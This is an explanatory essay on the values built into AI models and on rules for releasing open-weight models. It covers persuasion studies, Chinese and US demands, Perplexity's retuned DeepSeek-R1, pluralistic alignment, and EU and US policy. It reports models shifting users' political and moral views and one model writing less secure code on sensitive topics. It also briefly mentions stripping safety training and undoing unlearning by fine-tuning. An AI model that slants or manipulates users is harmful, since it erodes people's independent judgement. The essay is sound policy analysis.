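In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the slant into the model's instructions. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) instead examined the leanings models had on release. The experiment included 935 registered US voters and took place while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Of these voters, 695 discussed the candidates' policies over five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo or the open-weight Llama 3 70B, none of which had been told to persuade anyone.

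Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is equivalent to about 2% of the total support switching sides, since each switched vote changes the lead by two votes. Nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support, and 24% of neutral participants moved to Biden. Potter and colleagues could not tell which features of the conversations caused these changes. Among neutral participants, the shift was larger when the model's answers leaned further towards Biden, but this is only a correlation.

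Potter and colleagues also asked models to vote 100 times each. The base version of Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, chose Biden 47 times, and its fine-tuned version chose him every time. Llama 3's votes for Biden rose from 85 to 100 after tuning. The base version of Qwen1.5 already chose Biden every time. Tuning increased support for Biden in two of the three models, but pre-training can also produce a leaning toward a candidate.

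Experiments seldom check whether such effects last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

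The study's design makes this result less certain. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed people towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument would be more convincing.

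Two other experiments found similar effects in different products. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI-written summary moved towards its position, though they had not asked a chatbot for anything. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 9 of 29 who talked to a balanced one. These groups are small, but the result counts against the idea that people ignore a model they disagree with.

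There is good evidence that a slanted model can change people's opinions, at least briefly. The evidence is weaker on how much models in ordinary products do this, because most of the experiments used stronger slants than a general-purpose assistant would normally have. Changing someone's opinion is also not always harmful, since it can mean correcting a false belief.

### Whether it helps to know about the slant

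Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias did little to protect them. Participants who were told the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, shifted their views about as much as those who weren't told.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) got a different result in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The warning cut the effect by 28%, mainly because people argued back more.

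A warning may work better when it tells people that the model is against their side, or when they are in a conversation and can object, but most of the influence remained in either case. If an outsider discovers a slant from published weights and a product carries a label about it, some users will avoid the product, but the label won't do much for those who keep using it. The warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also made people resist accurate corrections, so labels have a downside.

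### Values that governments ask for

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set out a test for the duty to uphold "core socialist values". A company should have at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. It also needs 500 questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of those. If a company fine-tunes its model to pass and then publishes the weights, users in other countries get a model shaped by the same test.

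In September 2025 the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to the Manhattan Institute, the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This was also true in English and with weights downloaded from Hugging Face, so the cause was not just a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found a smaller difference. When the questions were in Chinese, R1's answers contained Chinese propaganda about 1.5 times as often as those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and there was no gap in English. The rates were also low, at 2.42% for R1 and 1.58% for o3-mini-high in traditional Chinese. The American model had apparently picked up some official Chinese phrasing without any Chinese law requiring it. The two evaluations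 used different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Users who never ask about disputed subjects may rarely encounter these values.

A maker's values can affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The Manhattan Institute cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. This may be an unintended effect of fine-tuning, since training a model on one subject often changes its behaviour on others.

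The US government also has views on what values models should express. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for leading open models "founded on American values". According to the plan, open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan thus presents the spread of a country's values through open models as a reason to publish them. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI was therefore looking for one government's narratives and not for those of others, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

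In the same month, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Choosing that example is itself a political judgement. Someone on the left might regard a model that never mentions discrimination as slanted, and would be just as entitled to call their own view neutral.

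The American demands are narrower than the Chinese ones. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. It also lets a developer include ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily find out about them. Suppliers can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and the order directs agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A Chinese company that serves the public has no such option on subjects its government restricts.

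Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that Chinese open-weight models are spreading abroad and argues that the US should compete with safer ones. More American models might well help with safety, as he argues. But people in other countries, such as Kenya, would still have to choose between models with Chinese values and models with American values, without having had a say in either set of values.

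### Retuning DeepSeek-R1

Supporters of open weights have a strong reply to this whole concern, which is that anyone who dislikes a published model's values can change them, and the developer can't stop them. Users of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the host allows it, as some do.

The best-known test of the reply is R1 1776, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors. They built a classifier to recognise these subjects in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, as *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes. They removed prompts that contained personal information, wrote a factual answer to each remaining prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

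Asked how independence for Taiwan might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 stated Beijing's position without discussing the shares, according to Ollama's *r1-1776* download page. eWeek reports that R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, which included the risk of Chinese retaliation through export bans or cyberattacks. Perplexity also tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human and automated judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. It reported that the censorship was gone and that the model's ability in mathematics and reasoning was intact. Because the weights were public, outsiders could find the refusals that remained in the quantized copy.

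*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups besides the makers of R1 1776 that reduced R1's censorship by editing or compressing the weights most associated with it. It concludes that the censorship was neither permanent nor a thin layer over a neutral core.

If a model has no neutral core, whoever removes one set of values has to choose what replaces it. Perplexity named its version of DeepSeek R1 "R1 1776", a reference to American independence that does not suggest neutrality. The model's official page, *R1 1776*, calls its information "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company has not disclosed where it got the replacement answers. Perplexity's tests covered subjects that China censors, so they would not reveal a slant on American disputes. *AI Alignment is Censorship*,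 an essay on the website Reboot, makes the criticism more generally, arguing that every developer who aligns a model is controlling content and that calling this "alignment" hides the growing power of the companies that do it.

The criticism is strong for some subjects and very weak for others. The Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that describes this is more accurate than one that refuses to, which people can prefer without sharing American values. The status of Taiwan is different because governments disagree about it, and an answer that treats one government's position as obvious replaces one slant with another. Outsiders would need the 40,000 answers to tell which kind of change Perplexity mostly made. They can only sample the finished model's answers, which is still more than they could do if Perplexity had published nothing.

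### A model for every group

Eric Hartford, a programmer who publishes altered open models, argues in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* that American popular culture is not the only culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. He accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions. For other models, he proposes "composable alignment", in which a developer starts from a model without built-in restrictions and each group adds the values it wants.

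This would let any group that has a model choose its values. But it requires a starting model without values, and Potter and colleagues' results suggest that there may not be one. Qwen1.5 voted for Biden every time, even before anyone had tuned it to be an assistant. Removing a model's refusals leaves whatever leanings it learned from its training text, and people who download an "uncensored" model may wrongly assume that it has none.

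Members of a group also disagree with each other. A model for Muslims would have to favour some schools of Islamic law over others, and a believer from a smaller school could be no better off than before, with the added problem that the model is presented as representing their views. And if each group consults only its own model, its members may seldom meet the best arguments against their views. Hartford could answer that people already choose their own newspapers, and that forcing everyone to use the same model would be worse.

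### How many people can change a model

Hardly any users could retrain DeepSeek-R1 as Perplexity did. Standard full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores more than the weights. R1 has 671 billion weights, so it would need around 10,700 gigabytes, or 135 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Memory-saving methods can halve this, and low-rank adaptation or a smaller model needs much less memory, but someone still has to notice the unwanted values, write examples of better ones and check the result.

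Most people don't need to change a model themselves, because they can use a version that someone else has changed. Ollama's page for R1 1776 shows what appears to be a count of 405,500 downloads. The reply therefore works for people whose views are shared by some organisation capable of changing the model. Several such organisations worked on Chinese censorship because it was famous and American companies had commercial reasons to remove it. There might be no organisation willing to do the same for a bias against a small language community in Central Asia.

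There is little evidence on how often derivative models differ in values from the originals. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face with models that people had altered to get round safety training, a small number compared with the derivatives of Qwen alone. Those alterations mostly affect which requests a model refuses, and no one seems to have counted models that people retuned for different moral or political views. Many derivatives just compress or repackage the original. On this evidence, people can retune a released model, but most derivatives probably keep the values they started with.

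### Choosing values for more than one group

If most people will use a default, developers could try to choose it more fairly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model can accommodate people who disagree.

| Form of pluralism | How the model answers "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|
| Overton | It sets out the range of answers that reasonable people give |
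| Steerable | It answers from a particular viewpoint, such as a Jain's or a cattle farmer's, when someone asks for one |
| Distributional | If 20% of a chosen population think it is wrong, it says so in about 20% of its answers |

The Overton form is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. It suits a user who wants to understand a dispute, but the developer still has to decide which answers are reasonable. This is a bigger problem after a release, because the range of acceptable views on blasphemy, for example, differs greatly between Denmark and Pakistan.

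A steerable model leaves more of the choice to the user, but users have to ask, so it doesn't help people who don't know they are getting a default. Models also steer better towards some values than others. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that a request for one strong value tended to drown out others in the same instruction. Giving Microsoft's Phi-4 a profile of a group's values clearly improved its accuracy at predicting the survey answers of religious groups, from 44.5% to 57.4%, but it was still wrong more than 40% of the time.

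Distributional pluralism is most useful when researchers want a model to simulate a population. When one person asks one question, it leaves the answer to chance. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that standard fine-tuning makes distributional pluralism harder to achieve, because a tuned model's answers vary less than people's do. In the Mixtral votes, for example, the base model split almost evenly between the candidates, much as American voters do, while the tuned model always gave the same answer.

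None of the three forms settles who should pick the default. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative of the public, to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that sorts voters into groups with similar opinions.

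The organisers did not simply take the most popular statements. They used a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. Leaving out a small adjustment for groups with few votes, the score for a statement is

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{\text{members of group } g \text{ who agree}}{\text{members of group } g \text{ who vote}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, 90% of a group of 600 people agree with a statement, but only 20% of a group of 400 do. Overall support is 62%, and the score is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. If 62% of each group had agreed, overall support would be the same, but the score would be $0.62 \times 0.62 \approx 0.38$. Scoring statements this way makes it hard for a majority to impose a rule that a minority rejects.

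The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more emphasis on objective, balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. The two models reflected similar political views.

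This shows that a company can train a good model on rules that members of the public wrote without making it less capable. It is less informative about disputed values, because the scoring method left out statements that divided the groups, including opposing ones about whether individual liberty or the common good should come first. When the answer to a user's question depends on such a dispute, the training data or the developer's other choices determine how the model responds.

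### Consent after a release

The participants in the Anthropic experiment were all American. If the company had published the weights, people in Brazil or Indonesia could have been using the model within days without having had any say in its values. The same problem applies to the charter that the Swiss Apertus team wrote for its models. A vote in one country gives a default some legitimacy there, but it is hard to see why it would bind people elsewhere.

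Hosted models also have this problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell access in many countries under constitutions that their own staff wrote. A host could at least repeat the consultation in each country, set a different default for users there and update it if those users change their minds.

However, a released model lets each new community decide for itself. A hospital in São Paulo could read the charter, test the model on the questions its patients ask, change what its ethics committee objects to, and tell patients what it has done. Patients would not individually choose the model's values, but they rarely choose a hospital's other policies that way either. This kind of consent comes from the organisation that uses the model and the people it answers to, so it doesn't have to carry over from the original makers.

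For this to work, the hospital has to know which values the model has, and these are hard to tell from the weights alone. It also needs the skill to change the model or another model to switch to. An organisation that downloads an undocumented derivative because it is cheap has none of these, so its patients will get whatever values the model already has.

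## Conditions and rules for releasing tuned models

What a hospital in São Paulo can learn about a model and change in it depends on how the developer released it. A developer can host the model, publish its weights, or release it in other ways, and can combine several options or move from one to the next. The table applies five of these options to the same value-tuned model.

| Option | What outsiders can verify | Who can use the model | What the developer can still stop |
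|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | How the whole service answers, but not whether the weights, a system prompt or a filter produced the answer | Anyone the host accepts as a customer | Individual users, kinds of request or the whole service |
| Vetted access for researchers | Activations, unfiltered behaviour and perhaps the effects of fine-tuning; everyone else has to trust the researchers' reports | Approved researchers, for approved work | All access, if the weights stay on its own machines |
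| Staged release | As much as the current stage allows | A group that grows with each stage | The next stage, until the weights are public |
| Open weights under a use-restricting licence | The model's behaviour and internals, but not how it got its values | Anyone with the hardware or a host, except for uses the licence forbids | Only breaches that it discovers and can take to a court or a hosting site |
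| Full release with data and constitution | All of that, plus the intended values and the examples that taught them | Anyone, for any purpose if the licence is open | Only its own hosted copy |

Vetted access can give an auditor nearly everything releasing the weights would, but the developer usually chooses the auditors. An outside body could choose them instead.

A licence that bans covert political campaigning will deter a law-abiding firm but not a propagandist. Tse and colleagues add that the restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions of a model to sites like Hugging Face. For a value-tuned model, a licence may be more useful for requiring disclosure than for forbidding uses. Meta already makes products display the name Llama, and another developer could also require a link to its charter. That would help users who don't know which model they are talking to, and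 most companies would have little reason to break this rule.

Staging a release helps only if the developer is willing to stop it. A hosted stage would let people in several countries try the model and object to its charter while the developer can still change it for everyone.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI gives the most detailed guidance on choosing between these options. It adapts a general framework for advanced AI, in which many measures depend on the developer being able to control access, monitor use and withdraw a bad version. Across six stages of risk management, it replaces the measures that stop working once the weights are public.

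The developer begins with risk identification, listing what could go wrong, including accidents as well as misuse. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safety training, and a flaw in a popular base model, such as a bias, spreads to many products. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of humans losing control of AI because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

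To judge whether a release crosses a risk threshold, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after a skilled attacker has fine-tuned it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues give no formula and call for a "holistic judgment", so two honest developers could disagree about the same model, and one that is eager to publish could easily decide in its own favour.

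In the third stage, risk analysis, the developer attacks its own model before release, for example by fine-tuning it for hacking, and compares the result with existing models to estimate the marginal risk. It repeats the relevant tests after any major change to the data, training method or tools. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

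Risk evaluation then puts the model into one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release and adds safeguards.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release. If it discovers the danger only after publication, other people have to contain the harm.

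Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a well-chosen channel. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, and Z.ai released the weights last. The delay gave defenders time to prepare but didn't change what an attacker could eventually download.

The fifth stage, risk mitigation, focuses on measures that keep working after release, such as filtering the pre-training data. Training a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge is much less durable, since researchers have undone it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers can also publish a guard model, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anyone can switch it off, but it still protects honest users from accidents.

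The last stage is risk governance. The developer needs people with the authority to delay a release, and the companies that adapt or host the model need their own procedures. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is unsettled when someone modifies a model and causes harm.

### What a small team can do

Suppose three university researchers have tuned an 8-billion-weight model to give advice in keeping with Buddhist ethics. Their model is far below the frontier, so the framework isn't really meant for them, but they could carry out a good part of it:

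- write down the likely misuses and accidents
- put the same harmful requests to the model before and after tuning, to see whether the tuning weakened its refusals
- fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, and compare it with an altered model that people can already download
- give the model to a few outside reviewers for a month before publishing it
- release the test results and a guard model with the weights, and provide an address for reports of problems

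Comparing the model before and after tuning is probably the most useful item, because it costs little and any damage it reveals would come from the team's own tuning. The team can't filter the pre-training data of a model that someone else trained, and it probably can't afford biosecurity specialists. It also needs them less, since its tuning is unlikely to add dangerous knowledge that the original model lacked.

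A gap that matters more to this team is that none of the framework's six stages includes a statement of the values the developer chose. The framework discusses values mostly in terms of bias as a flaw and large-scale manipulation. The team should add a charter and its fine-tuning examples to the list.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers' basic duties are to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

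Open models are exempt from the first two duties. For a model to qualify, its provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. A developer who wants to restrict how a model is used therefore has to check that the model would still be exempt.

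The exemption also ends for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. As Tse and colleagues note, providers of such models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

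where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For the larger of the first Apertus models, this gives $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the line. For a model like Kimi K3, $N$ is the 104 billion weights it uses for each token, so it would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens.

The exemption is awkward for value-tuned models because providers of open models don't have to supply the technical documentation, which is the closest thing in these duties to a statement of intended values. The documentation has to explain the main design choices and what the provider designed the model to optimise for, though it goes to regulators on request and not to the public.

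Someone who modifies another developer's model can become a provider too. Tse and colleagues summarise the condition as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for such a change, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

An ordinary fine-tune comes nowhere near that. Maiya and colleagues trained each of their personas on about 14 million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, one of their starting models, had learned from about 15 trillion. Because $N$ is the same in both cases, it cancels out:

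$$\frac{C_{\text{tune}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{1.4 \times 10^{7}}{1.5 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.0000009.$$

The persona training would have to be more than 350,000 times as large to reach a third. The estimate leaves out extra passes over the data and the work of generating it, but even a thousandfold correction would leave the total far below a third.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 690 billion tokens, far more than any fine-tune described here used. When the original compute is known, the threshold is a third of that amount. The Apertus team trained its smaller model on 4 trillion additional tokens, 27% of the original 15 trillion, so an outside company that did the same would probably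 have stayed below the threshold.

A compute threshold is reasonable if the concern is new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but it is a poor guide to changes in values, which a small dataset can produce. Almost anyone who retunes a model's values will therefore be exempt from a provider's duties. This spares the three researchers a good deal of paperwork, but it also lets a company reverse a model's political leaning without having to document the change under these rules. A modifier who did exceed the threshold would have to document only the modification.

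### The United States

American policy has been more permissive. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, according to a blog post from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It recommended against restricting open weights at that time and advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his AI plan that July also encouraged open models.

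By mid-2026, hacking by AI models had made the Trump administration more cautious. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme to review the most advanced models. Officials then told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI had measured how often DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, so the halt threatened one of the few official public checks on a model's values. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 have since become public.

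On 4 August, the White House told leading AI companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reports that the White House had no immediate comment. American open models are also exempt, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), though officials may test open models later if their abilities increase sharply. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also report an exemption for open models generally.

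No official text was available to confirm any of this. The White House finalised the programme's rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exemption may matter less than the headlines suggest. The programme is voluntary, so a Chinese company could have declined anyway. Officials can also download and test any published model without permission, though by then they can't prevent its release.

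Congress has moved slowly. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, listed as H.R. 10152 in the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026), passed that subcommittee on 1 September 2026. The bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) shows that its sponsor, the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, introduced it five days earlier, and lists it as still in committee. To become law, it must pass the full committee and both chambers before early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, and get the president's signature.

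The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and to assess models from foreign adversaries, including for accuracy and censorship (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would publish its findings, which would give users official information about some models' values. It would also compare those models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but the office's summary includes no plan to check American models for slant.

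Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would base a developer's duties on what its models can do. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. People who want to know where a model's values came from could therefore lose one source of information while gaining others.

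The bill was still in committee in September, when senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That might leave the California law in force, depending on how the final text compares the two.

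### Mandatory testing or no premature restrictions

In his reply to the industry letter on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei proposes that the government require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He speaks approvingly of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

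His best argument is that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Giving defenders the same model would not close that gap. He doesn't assume that open models will fail, and mentions research on training dangerous abilities into separate modules that a developer could leave out of the published version. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

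*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and argues that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so defenders need models of similar ability.

The two positions overlap more than the public argument suggests. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights, and the signatories favour rigorous evaluation. They differ mainly over what should happen when a test predicts harm that has not yet happened. If developers may publish a model until someone demonstrates harm, the evidence will come when they can no longer withdraw it. This is a strong reason to test the most capable models before release. But a prediction can be wrong, and a government that can block a release might use that power to protect favoured companies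 or suppress a model whose politics it dislikes. Publishing the tests and pass marks in advance would reduce that danger, so the secrecy of the White House rules sets a poor precedent.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that would get more American models published. AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks.

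None of these proposals directly addresses a model's values. Alignment tests usually look for problems like deception or sabotage, and a model could pass them all while favouring one side on abortion. Amodei's exemption would probably cover most value-tuned models because they are small. The signatories' "demonstrated harms" would be hard to show for a slight slant that moves many people's opinions a little. Their requests to policymakers do not cover disclosure of a model's values.

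Extending mandatory tests to values would be a mistake, because officials would then decide which political and moral views a model may express. China already requires such tests for public AI services, and the US order on ideological neutrality moves in that direction for federal purchases. A better rule could require developers that deliberately tune a model for particular values to publish their charter and a description of the tuning data, whether or not they release the weights, without needing approval for the contents.
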